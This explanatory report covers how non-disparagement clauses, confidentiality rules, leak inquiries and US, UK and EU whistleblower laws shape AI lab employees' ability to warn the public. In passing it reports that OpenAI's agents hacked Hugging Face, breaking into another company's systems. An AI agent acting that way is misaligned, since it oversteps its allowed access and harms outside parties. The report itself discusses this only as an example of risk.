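The scandal led people to ask whether other labs had similar terms. In the summer of 2024 a critic alleged on an online forum that Anthropic had asked at least some staff to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied there in July that the company had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US. He said it had decided that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June.

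McCandlish said Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity. This is an important difference from OpenAI, because a person who refuses severance gives up new money but keeps what they have already earned. He also said anyone who had signed was free to say so, and expressed regret that some agreements had been unclear about this. A former employee replied that his own agreement had very explicitly barred him from discussing its existence.

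Anthropic's promise about old agreements was narrower than OpenAI's release. Anthropic said it would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. Read literally, the promise did not cover a former employee who wanted to criticize, for example, how the company treated its contractors.

### The dispute at Google DeepMind

Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who complained to Bloomberg about her leaders' vague reassurances, worked on routing electricity more efficiently through power grids. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped working in April 2026, the day after Google announced a classified AI contract with the US military. She used sick leave and holiday to stay away, and formally resigned on 20 October.

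Liguori then told the BBC that her contract banned her from criticizing Google for the rest of her life and that she had decided to ignore this. In *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, Breese (2026) reports that she had always been ready to lose her job over her activism but thought that "being sued by Google is different". The next day, the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch wrote on X that staff were scared to speak about AI safety and warfare because of such contracts. Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'* (2026) reproduced his post.

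A second DeepMind researcher resigned in October over the company's military work. According to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026), the two resignations prompted British colleagues to check their contracts, where they found the same kind of clause. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that many had to sign it to get the job. Some seem to have worked under the ban for years without noticing or remembering it.

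The Washington Post reported the dispute on 3 November. Its reporters had read one employment contract and interviewed two current employees, who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. The ban in the contract had no end date and continued after employees left, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish account of the report. Dozens of colleagues had joined a discussion of the contracts on an internal messaging platform. Some criticized the clause openly, and others posted emoji that alluded to George Orwell's *1984*.

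One contract and two interviews show that the clause exists and that some staff object to it, but not how many people it covers. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) notes that this number is not public. Breese says Google employees sign the agreement, while International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) says some London-based staff do. The narrower description fits the evidence better.

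Google made two concessions, though neither changed a contract that staff had already signed. An executive told UK employees that the company would not enforce the ban against people who criticized Google after leaving. A spokesperson said Google had recently removed the part of its contracts for new hires that extended the ban beyond their employment. Breese presents the executive's assurance as a retreat, and it may have been one. But Google says it does not enforce such terms against former staff, and that could already have been its practice.

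The concessions mostly help people who have left or have yet to join. New employees apparently still agree not to criticize Google while they work there. Google's promise to current employees with older contracts covers them only after they resign, so someone who wants to warn the public and keep their job has gained very little. That promise concerns criticism, and there are no reports that Google has relaxed its confidentiality rules.

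Google said it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and had internal channels for raising concerns. But Liguori told Breese that a senior manager refused to let her raise Google's cloud contract with Israel in a team meeting. She then posted links to news articles about the contract, and says that those containing the word "genocide" disappeared because company policy prohibited "aggressive language". Internal channels also only let staff warn managers about a danger, not the public.

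The staff want Google to delete the clause from existing contracts. According to International Business Times, they argue that assurances from executives leave them uncertain about what they may say. The executive who gives an assurance may leave, and the company may change its mind when the criticism becomes more damaging. A court might hold Google to its word, but a former employee would find out only through a lawsuit. If Google never intends to use the clause, it would lose little by deleting it.

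### How an unenforceable clause can still deter people

One of the anonymous DeepMind employees told the Post that if the clause was not enforceable, "then the reason is to basically intimidate people". That may be too suspicious, since lawyers reuse old templates and a clause can survive for years because nobody has a reason to remove it, though it can still frighten people even if nobody meant it to.

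Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign its exit agreement. The New York Times reported that he was prepared to give up vested equity worth about $1.7 million. Imagine a colleague with the same equity who did sign, and who is now deciding whether to give a critical interview. Suppose she believes there is a 5% chance that OpenAI would take her equity if she did. The 5% is invented, since nobody has published an estimate. Her expected loss is:

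0.05 × $1,700,000 = $85,000

Even if she thought the chance was only 1%, her expected loss would be $17,000 before legal costs, and newspapers don't pay for interviews. She bears all the risk of speaking, though most of the benefit goes to the public.

For many people $85,000 would understate the problem. Kokotajlo said the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth, which implies a total of roughly $2 million. Losing it would have left about $300,000. Economists often assume that each halving of a person's wealth hurts equally, however rich they were to begin with. Under that assumption, facing the 5% risk is as bad as having this much wealth for certain:

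2.0^0.95 × 0.3^0.05 ≈ 1.82 million dollars

So she should be willing to pay about $180,000 to avoid the risk, more than twice the expected loss. A colleague with $20 million in other savings would care much less about the same threat.

These sums depend on what she believes, which may be quite different from the truth. OpenAI says it never took back anyone's vested equity, but its former staff could not have known that it never would. A lawyer might have told them that the clause was weak, and some laws void such terms for certain disclosures. But legal advice costs money, and so does defending a lawsuit, even for someone who expects to win. The clause can therefore keep former staff quiet even if the company never goes to court.

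Barnes's account is a useful check on this argument, because the money seems not to have affected her. She recalled never having considered that OpenAI could take her equity. She had also assumed that the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism, because the strict reading seemed absurd. If the clause influenced her at all, she thought, it was because she wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that labs would trust her with confidential information.

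That motive applies even when there is no chance of a lawsuit. It also helps explain why DeepMind staff might not be satisfied with a promise not to enforce their agreements, since a person who cares about keeping their word has still given it. But Barnes is only one person, and her work at METR depended on the labs' trust. An engineer with a mortgage and no plans to work with OpenAI again might have worried much more about the equity.

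Barnes also thought that confidentiality agreements discouraged criticism of labs more than non-disparagement clauses did. She reasoned that criticism based on something a person saw inside the company would already breach confidentiality, so a non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information. This seems right for detailed criticism. But a non-disparagement clause also blocks general statements of distrust, which people take seriously when they come from a former safety researcher.

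Liguori thought staff overestimated the danger, and told Ette Media that the boundaries employees perceive differ from the real ones. Google's assurance to UK staff, which came about two weeks after she resigned, somewhat supports her view. But she had to take the risk before she knew how the company would respond.

### The employers' case and narrower clauses

Some people who are very worried about AI still defend confidentiality agreements. One commenter on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* supported contracts that stop staff from sharing ways to make models more capable, but opposed contracts that stop them from criticizing AI companies. If advanced AI is dangerous, a leaked training method could do harm by helping less careful developers catch up.

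The best defence of non-disparagement clauses is that they can be part of a fair bargain. An employer and a departing employee who dislike each other may both want to avoid a public quarrel. The employee gets money and perhaps a promise that the company won't criticize them to their next employer. The company avoids accusations it might not be able to answer without revealing private facts about the person's work. Spider's Web adds that criticizing an employer doesn't make an employee impartial. Employees can misjudge a risk, lack the full context or disagree with the company's strategy.

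Readers should keep this in mind when they hear from a former employee, but it is a weak reason to keep that employee silent, because the company can reply through its communications team. Staff who agree to stay silent should also get something in return that they haven't already earned. OpenAI's staff had to give up either their freedom to speak or money they had already earned, and the secrecy clause kept everyone else from knowing they had made that choice.

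Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, thought some critics had exaggerated the effect on people who went on to government or safety-testing jobs. He pointed out that such people already have reason to avoid disparaging a company, because they want to look impartial. He also thought *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* had read one part of the agreement too broadly. That part forbade interfering with OpenAI's relationships with investors, suppliers and others, which he took to mean stealing business relationships. The post had read it as a ban on anything that might harm the business, but later acknowledged that he might be right. Hilton still called OpenAI's wide use of the agreements highly inappropriate, given the technology it was developing.

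Critics have proposed narrower terms, the simplest of which is a time limit. A one-year clause would give both sides time to calm down after a bitter departure, whereas a lifetime clause also covers models the company has not yet developed. Even with a one-year limit, a lab may release several models before the person is free to talk about the first.

An exception for safety would let former staff speak sooner. In June 2024, current and former lab employees published an open letter asking companies not to ban criticism over risk-related concerns. But it is hard to decide what counts as safety. Liguori objected to military contracts, and told Ette Media that AI may be most dangerous when it works exactly as designed. A company lawyer could argue that her objection was political rather than about safety. To protect her, the company would have to name military use, surveillance and other harms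 to the public in the exception, or drop the ban on criticism altogether.

Barnes favoured dropping the non-disparagement clause. She also wanted clear protection for employees who report safety concerns, even when they have to disclose confidential information. That protection goes further than changing the clause, and a lab would have more reason to resist it. One compromise is to let staff give the confidential details to a regulator while telling the public only that a problem exists.

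She also liked an idea from Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher. A lab would underline certain public statements, such as a promise to pause development if a model became too dangerous. Staff could anonymously add objections, which the lab would have to display beside the statement. Readers would learn that somebody inside disagreed without any employee having to speak to a reporter, and the lab could still keep its training methods secret. But the lab would choose which statements to underline, and staff would have to believe that it could not work out who had objected.

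## Why staff stay silent, and how some speak out

Many employees would still say nothing to reporters if every lab dropped its non-disparagement clauses. A company imposes silence when it forbids people to speak or threatens to punish them for it, but employees can also choose silence when they could speak without breaking a rule.

In practice, it can be hard to separate an employee's own choice to stay silent from the company's influence. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign its exit agreement, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI. Someone who drops a paper because a colleague had trouble with a similar one has made a choice, but the company has influenced it.

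### Why people who could speak often don't

Money can keep staff quiet even if nobody threatens to take it away. An employee who owns shares may lose money if a warning frightens investors or leads to a law that slows the company. In November 2023 the vast majority of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit unless Sam Altman returned as chief executive. Platformer noted that the company's commercial prospects had made their equity worth millions of dollars. They may also have acted because they liked Altman or distrusted the board.

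A critic also has few other places to do the same work, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Someone who has publicly attacked one of these companies may wonder whether the others would hire them. Critics who stay can lose smaller things, such as permission to give interviews or a say in important decisions.

Loyalty affects whether people speak and how. Alex Turner, the DeepMind research scientist who criticized Google's Pentagon deal on X, avoided speaking to reporters, even off the record, throughout his internal campaign against the deal because he wanted to do right by his colleagues. When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that the company had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, he added that he believed it was "trying its best" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He may have added this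 because it is his honest opinion, not out of loyalty.

Some employees think they can do more good by keeping the trust of the people in charge. Demis Hassabis has described making such a choice after he failed to get Google to give DeepMind a more independent legal structure. He decided to earn Google's trust so that he would be part of the discussion when a safety question came up.

Others doubt their own judgment. An engineer may see one alarming test result and miss the later one that explained it, or assume that a senior colleague is dealing with the problem. Even Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 made headlines worldwide, told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what competition would make it do later, and a more hesitant person with the same evidence might have waited.

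Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI* reports that Coxon also said executives and senior researchers sound measured in public but express sharper fear in private. In a post quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026), Samuel Marks, who still works at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff usually have the most equity and influence, so if Coxon and Marks are right, the most concerned employees also risk losing the most by speaking out.

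### What happened when Alex Turner asked for help

Turner later published a long account of his campaign. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Turner wanted Google to rule out mass surveillance and weapons that choose their own targets. He posted about this in an internal discussion channel, and more than 125 colleagues gave the post a heart. He and a few friends then collected about 250 signatures in a day or two for a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

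Turner had much less success when he asked senior people to do more than sign their names. Dean did more in public than Google's other executives, since he signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, which was in court with the Pentagon after refusing to drop its own limits on military use. But when Turner proposed over lunch that Dean lead a body to review military contracts, Dean did not take up the idea. Turner also sent Hassabis a 25-page plan, and Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They didn't reply. After a reminder, one of them sent Turner to more junior colleagues, who liked the plan but said he would not hear back for months. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that news of the signed deal came out in late April and that Turner resigned over it.

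People outside Google disappointed Turner too. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons for more than a decade, told a conference that the government's treatment of Anthropic was an "extortion racket". He also said his organisation would probably poll its members on a public statement if there was time, but Turner says it never did. Russell did not work for Google, so a Google contract cannot explain this.

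Turner left out most of what people told him in private, and advised readers to keep in mind that they couldn't check his descriptions. He also couldn't see everything his colleagues did. He knew of one senior person working hard to stop the deal, and there may have been others. Several managers assured him that Google would never accept such terms, so they may have seen no need to act. Others may have disagreed with him, as Hassabis apparently did when he argued that a more dangerous world required companies to work with governments.

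Turner considered the excuse that people were saving their political capital for a more important moment. He accepted that this could explain avoiding a public statement, but not refusing a private introduction to somebody at Google. He says he also asked Russell's organisation for such an introduction and did not get one.

His account also helps explain why employees find it hard to act together. He thought Google would ignore the resignations of 100 ordinary engineers but not those of a few people it could not replace. But if several senior people agreed to threaten to leave, the company could offer some of them large bonuses to stay. None would know how committed the others were, and each might conclude that leaving alone would achieve nothing.

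### The argument for staying quiet inside a lab

The online dispute over whether safety researchers should accept a cautious media policy was partly about how much influence they gain by accepting it. The critic thought it would be enough for researchers to mention in a friendly aside during an interview that the race to superintelligence was insane and that stopping would be better, and didn't expect them to campaign against their employers.

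The DeepMind researcher expected that even someone who did this would probably lose permission to give interviews. The researcher could accept that, because interviews were a small part of the job's value compared with research and persuading technical teams to use safer methods.

The critic replied that companies use alignment research to justify dangerous work, so researchers who stay and say nothing help make the race look responsible. If they all resigned and explained why, governments might take notice. The DeepMind researcher doubted this because much ordinary work on making models follow instructions can pass for safety research, and most people who do it would not resign. A company could still tell politicians it had plenty of safety staff.

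This last point seems right about a mass resignation, but it doesn't justify staying and keeping quiet about the danger. The critic had a more practical suggestion for those who stay. A researcher warned by the press office could challenge the warning and ask senior managers to decide. If the managers backed the researcher, other staff could speak more freely. If they didn't, the researcher would have learned something important about the company.

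### Leaking anonymously

An anonymous source can give a reporter evidence and keep their job if the company doesn't find out. The two DeepMind employees who discussed their contracts with *The Washington Post* did so anonymously, as did whoever gave *The New York Times* the petition to Dean, although Turner had told the signatories not to share it outside Google.

The risk of being identified depends on how many people had the information. Hundreds of employees had seen the petition, so Google would have struggled to identify the source. A memo that only five people received is much more dangerous to leak. Anonymity also makes a source less convincing, because readers cannot judge the person's motives or position. If a company responds to a leak by letting fewer people see sensitive documents, the leaker's colleagues will know less about what the company is doing.

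### Signing a letter with others

In June 2024, 13 people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The letter made four requests, and the labs have met them unevenly:

| What the letter asked of AI labs | Position in December 2026 |
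|---|---|
| Don't ban or punish criticism about risks | OpenAI and Anthropic removed the clauses from their standard agreements in 2024. Google DeepMind still has one in some UK contracts |
| Give staff an anonymous way to warn the board, regulators and an independent body | Partly met. OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline, but staff also wanted a route to people outside the company |
| Let staff raise risks in public if they protect trade secrets | Varies. Anthropic's safety staff have done so under their own names |
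| Don't punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | No lab is known to have agreed |

A company could object that the last request would let each employee decide when the other routes had failed. If the company refuses the request, however, staff can warn the public that something is wrong but have to withhold the evidence.

Platformer complained about this lack of evidence. In the press coverage, it found only one specific allegation from Kokotajlo, that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer allowed that the signatories' agreements might have stopped them from saying more, but thought they had failed to connect their fears to particular products and decisions. The criticism was fair at the time, but the allegation gained some support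 when Microsoft later conceded that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India before a joint safety board reviewed it. OpenAI responded to the letter by saying that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

Later letters had far more signatories. In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees signed one asking the company to refuse classified AI contracts. In July, more than 1,300 lab employees, including some senior researchers at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, asked for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to Nolan. A company can't easily punish 1,300 people, which makes signing safer. The July letter's requests were also less awkward than those in the 2024 letter because they concerned the pace of the whole industry, so signatories didn't have to accuse their own employer of anything.

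### Posting under one's own name

Hubinger, Marks and Joe Benton supported Coxon publicly while they still worked at Anthropic. There are no reports that the company disciplined them. Marks began by saying he was posting in a personal capacity and was careful to describe AI developers in general.

A personal post may still pass through the company's communications team. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced in a post that he was leaving the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to work on the character of Anthropic's AI models. He wrote that he had shown the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, but was speaking only for himself. He didn't say that they had asked for changes. Most employees don't say whether the company saw a post first.

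Hubinger's post also drew criticism that he may not have expected. According to Axios, many people saw it as either a terrible communications mistake or a calculated attempt to market Anthropic through fear, weeks before a share offering that could value the company at $2 trillion. Employees with a financial interest in their company can have trouble convincing the public that their warnings are sincere.

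### Resigning in public

Resigning removes part of that suspicion. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI risk. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned in March 2026 on "principle" over the company's agreement with the Pentagon.

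Coxon's resignation reached many more people. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to win the race because their competitors would be less careful. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the post had 169 million views within a week.

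He told Axios that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, so he no longer gained from raising the company's value. He still owned equity in OpenAI. Axios presumed that researchers who had resigned from other labs, particularly Google, had waited until their stock vested.

Coxon's critics complained that he gave no evidence. Forlini (2026) objected in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that he shared no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a warning. She also quoted the journalist Ian Krietzberg, who said that Coxon was not revealing any non-public information. A confidentiality agreement could explain this. But Coxon had told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety, so he may have had no particular scandal to reveal. His argument was about where competition would lead,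 which a leaked email could do little to support. Forlini saw one advantage in his vagueness, because other researchers might find it easier to speak if nobody expected proof from them.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered the Associated Press (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). An Anthropic spokesperson later said that the company had been open for years about AI's promise and dangers, and that it built strong safeguards into its models, according to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree", but published a plan to keep building, according to paddo. Reporters have difficulty pursuing a dispute when the company mostly accepts the accusation and carries on.

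Two former DeepMind researchers spoke out the following week. On 14 September one of them warned that AI could "kill all humans" and that time to prevent this might be running out (CNA, *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'*, 2026). This was apparently Bilal Chughtai, who had left in July. Josh Engels, who had recently left the lab's AGI safety team, said AI could cause "immense harm" within five years (Hindustan Times, *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’*, 2026). According to Kanchwala's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (2026), Chughtai feared that AI was advancing faster than alignment research. Both men's warnings were about the technology and revealed little about what they had seen at Google.

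David Robinson had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he argued that OpenAI rushed from launch to launch and that its culture was broken, so another rule would not fix the problem. He said that the company's practice of looking for failures after release and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the models become more capable. He repeated his criticism of the culture on NPR a week later (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

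One of Robinson's examples was the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He could discuss it without revealing a secret because the public already knew about it. His experience made his interpretation valuable, but readers still could not see the drafts, objections and deadlines behind the 12 reports. OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices, but this did not settle whether its launch schedule left enough time for them.

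### How companies look for leakers

A large company usually begins a leak inquiry by working out who had access to the information. Computer logs may show who opened, copied or printed a document. Investigators can check messages on work accounts and devices, then interview the people they haven't ruled out. Some companies also give each group a slightly different version of a document, so that a quotation in the press identifies the group it came from. These are general corporate methods, and outsiders rarely learn which ones a particular AI lab used.

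In February 2025 Meta said it had fired about 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company. The announcement followed news reports about internal meetings and unannounced products, so it was not specifically about AI safety. Meta also said it expected to fire more people, so the remaining staff knew it was still looking for leakers.

By early October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Bot Mutiny. There was no reported connection with Robinson's resignation. "Mishandling" could mean anything from giving documents to a reporter to storing them in the wrong place, so the dismissals don't prove that OpenAI punished anyone for giving a warning. They may still frighten other safety staff, who have to guess which behaviour led to the dismissals.

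### Stealing secrets and warning about risks

Companies have good reason to investigate theft. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files about Google's AI computing systems to a personal account while secretly working with technology companies in China. The files were valuable because they could help a competitor, and they contained no warning of danger.

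An employee who tells the public that a lab skipped a safety test discloses confidential information, but a competitor can't use it to build a better model. The purpose, the audience and the amount of material help distinguish a warning from a theft. Somebody who reveals one test result to a regulator has a much better case than somebody who copies a whole folder of code and later calls it evidence, though a confidentiality agreement may forbid both.

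Leopold Aschenbrenner's case is harder to classify. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, reportedly for leaking. By his account, he had written a document about the safety and security measures the company would need on the way to AGI, and had shared it with three outside researchers for comment. He says he checked it for sensitive material first, and that OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI denied dismissing him for raising security concerns.

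A company's planning date could interest a competitor, but it could also help the public judge how soon the company expected to build a technology it called dangerous. If Aschenbrenner's description is accurate, he was seeking advice about a risk and gained nothing by sharing the document, so his action looks much more like disclosure than theft. But OpenAI has not published the document, so outsiders cannot check whether it contained anything more sensitive.

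## What the law protects when staff talk to reporters or regulators

The First Amendment does not protect an employee whom a lab fires for talking to a reporter, because it restrains the US government, not private companies. Most American employees work "at will", so an employer may fire them for any reason that no law forbids. The employee has to find a statute that covers the case, and each statute protects only certain people who disclose certain information to certain recipients. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, shared his security document with outside researchers, and whistleblower laws rarely protect disclosures to them.

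The table shows whether the main laws would help an engineer in the following hypothetical case. She works in San Francisco, where she tests a new model and finds that it can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Her lab knows this and releases the model anyway, without breaking any law. She describes the test result to a reporter, and the lab fires her when the article appears. In the last two rows, she works in London or Paris instead.

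| Law | Who may speak | About what | To whom | The engineer who told a reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Labor Relations Act (US) | Employees who are not supervisors, acting with or for colleagues | Pay and working conditions | Anyone, including journalists | No protection: danger to the public is not a working condition |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 (US) | Anyone | Possible breaches of securities law | Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | No protection: no breach, and a reporter is not the SEC |
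| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US) | Staff of listed companies | Suspected fraud and breaches of securities rules | Federal agencies, Congress, managers | No protection, for the same reasons |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act (US) | Employees and contractors | Trade secrets that help to report a suspected crime or other breach of law | Officials and lawyers, in confidence | No protection, for the same reasons |
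| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees | Breaches of any law or regulation | Government agencies, managers | No protection, for the same reasons |
| California's limits on silencing agreements | Employees | Working conditions and unlawful acts at work | Anyone, including journalists | No protection: the release was lawful |
| California's SB 53 | Staff who assess or manage serious safety risks | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the state's AI safety law | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers | No protection: a reporter is not an authority |
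| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US, proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security holes, failure to deal with a serious danger | Regulators, police, Congress, managers | No protection even if it passes: a reporter is not an authority |
| Employment Rights Act 1996 (UK) | Current and former workers | Crimes, breaches of law, danger to health or safety | The employer and listed regulators; journalists on strict conditions | Possible protection |
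| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others | Breaches of certain EU laws, now including the AI Act | The employer and authorities; journalists on strict conditions | No protection, unless the release at least defeats the purpose of the AI Act |

### Talking about pay and working conditions

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", which can include going to the press. A hospital in Maine dismissed Karen-Jo Young after she wrote to a local newspaper about staff shortages. The hospital's media policy barred staff from contacting reporters without involving its communications department. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, found both the dismissal and the policy unlawful, and a federal appeals court upheld the board's decision in 2021.

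An AI lab therefore takes a legal risk if its media policy forbids all unapproved contact with reporters. The law could protect an engineer who tells a newspaper, on behalf of her team, that they work 80-hour weeks before every launch. In 2019 Google settled a case with the Board by telling its staff that they could discuss matters such as pay with journalists without asking permission.

The act doesn't cover supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgment in tasks such as hiring, disciplining or directing others. A researcher who manages a small team may therefore have no protection for a complaint that the team's members could safely make. A "lead" who only gives technical advice may still be covered, because job titles don't decide who counts as a supervisor.

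The act also gives weak protection to criticism of a product. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes. The technicians were in a dispute over their contract, but the leaflets didn't mention it. The engineer's claim to protection is weak for the same reason. It would be stronger if she and her colleagues had complained that the lab gave them three days to do a month of safety tests, because that concerns their workload as well as the model.

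In *Stericycle* (2023), the Board set the test for whether a workplace rule is lawful. It presumes that a rule is unlawful if an employee who depends on the job and is thinking of using these rights could reasonably read the rule as a threat. The company can still defend the rule by proving that it serves a legitimate and substantial interest that a narrower rule could not. The president appoints the Board's members, and earlier majorities used tests that were easier on employers, so a media policy may become lawful or unlawful even if the company doesn't change it.

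The Board also ruled in 2023, in *McLaren Macomb*, that a different hospital had broken the law merely by offering laid-off staff severance pay in return for broad promises of secrecy and silence. The ruling limits the severance terms that labs can offer ordinary staff in the US, but it gives managers little protection.

California law fills some of these gaps. Employers there may not discipline employees, including supervisors, for disclosing information about working conditions, though the law doesn't allow employees to reveal trade secrets. Since 2022 the Silenced No More Act has also barred companies from using employment and severance agreements to stop staff from discussing acts at work that they reasonably believe are unlawful. Neither law limits whom employees may tell, so they can take a story of harassment or an illegal dismissal to a newspaper. But neither law covers disclosures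 about a lawful model release, because the release is not an unlawful act or a working condition.

### Reporting that the company broke the law

Under SEC Rule 21F-17, no one may stop a person from telling the commission's staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also covers private companies. Whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI over its exit agreements, according to an article in The Information on the company's new reporting policy.

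A safety problem can also be a securities problem if the company has lied to investors about it. Suppose the engineer's lab had falsely told investors that the model passed the virus test. The lab could not use her confidentiality agreement to stop her from sending the result to the SEC, but it could still enforce the agreement if she gave the result to a newspaper.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff of listed companies, such as Google and Meta, who report suspected fraud. Boeing fired two auditors for giving information about its financial controls to the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer*. They sued under the act and lost. An appeals court ruled in 2011 that the act protects reports to federal agencies, Congress and supervisors, but not to the press.

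Whistleblowers often need documents to prove their claims, and the documents may contain trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives employees immunity for disclosing them in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. An employee who is unsure whether the company has broken the law can therefore show the evidence to a lawyer before deciding what to do. There is no similar immunity for showing it to a reporter.

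California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, has covered employees of AI labs since before anyone wrote a statute about AI. The Institute for Law & AI noted this coverage in its comments on a report that had omitted the section. The law gives considerable protection to employees who report a breach of any federal, state or local law to a government agency or a manager at their company, and it bars employers from adopting policies that prevent such reports.

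### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some warnings about lawful conduct. A lab may not punish a covered employee for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists and report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. If the engineer had sent her test result to the attorney general, she would have had a good case.

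The law has two other limits. It covers only staff whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so someone who trains models and notices a danger by accident may not qualify. The danger must also be one of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, a threshold that Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) object to in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. A virus could easily cross it, but many serious failures would not.

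If an employee had foreseen that OpenAI's agents might break into another company's systems, as happened with Hugging Face in July 2026, it is unclear whether any federal law would have protected a warning to the government. SB 53 might not have protected it either, because the employee would have had to foresee a disaster, not just a break-in.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and a company that doesn't follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Before this, a regulator who heard that a lab had ignored a voluntary safety commitment might have had no reason to get involved. If the engineer's lab had written in its framework that it would never release a model that failed the virus test, the release would now be unlawful. She could then also report it as a breach of law under section 1102.5,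 even if her job had nothing to do with safety.

According to Sayidali and colleagues, most states protect only reports of legal violations, but New York also protects employees who tell a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

No federal law written for AI companies fills the gap. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties proposed one, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025). It would cover breaches of federal law, security failures that could let somebody steal an advanced system, and any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Under this wording, an employee would have to show both a danger and a reasonable belief that the company had failed to deal with it properly, which would let the company argue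 that its safeguards were adequate.

Under the U.S. Senate bill, an employee could complain to the Department of Labor and then go to court if the department took longer than 180 days to decide. An employee who won would get the job back and twice the lost pay, with interest. No contract could waive these rights, and a company could not force the employee into private arbitration first. The bill borrows its rules of proof from a law for airline workers. The employee would only have to show that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her without the report.

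Rules of proof that favour the employee would matter because companies rarely admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objection to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objection and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Such rules would help an honest whistleblower, but they would also make it harder to dismiss someone who had raised a concern and then behaved badly.

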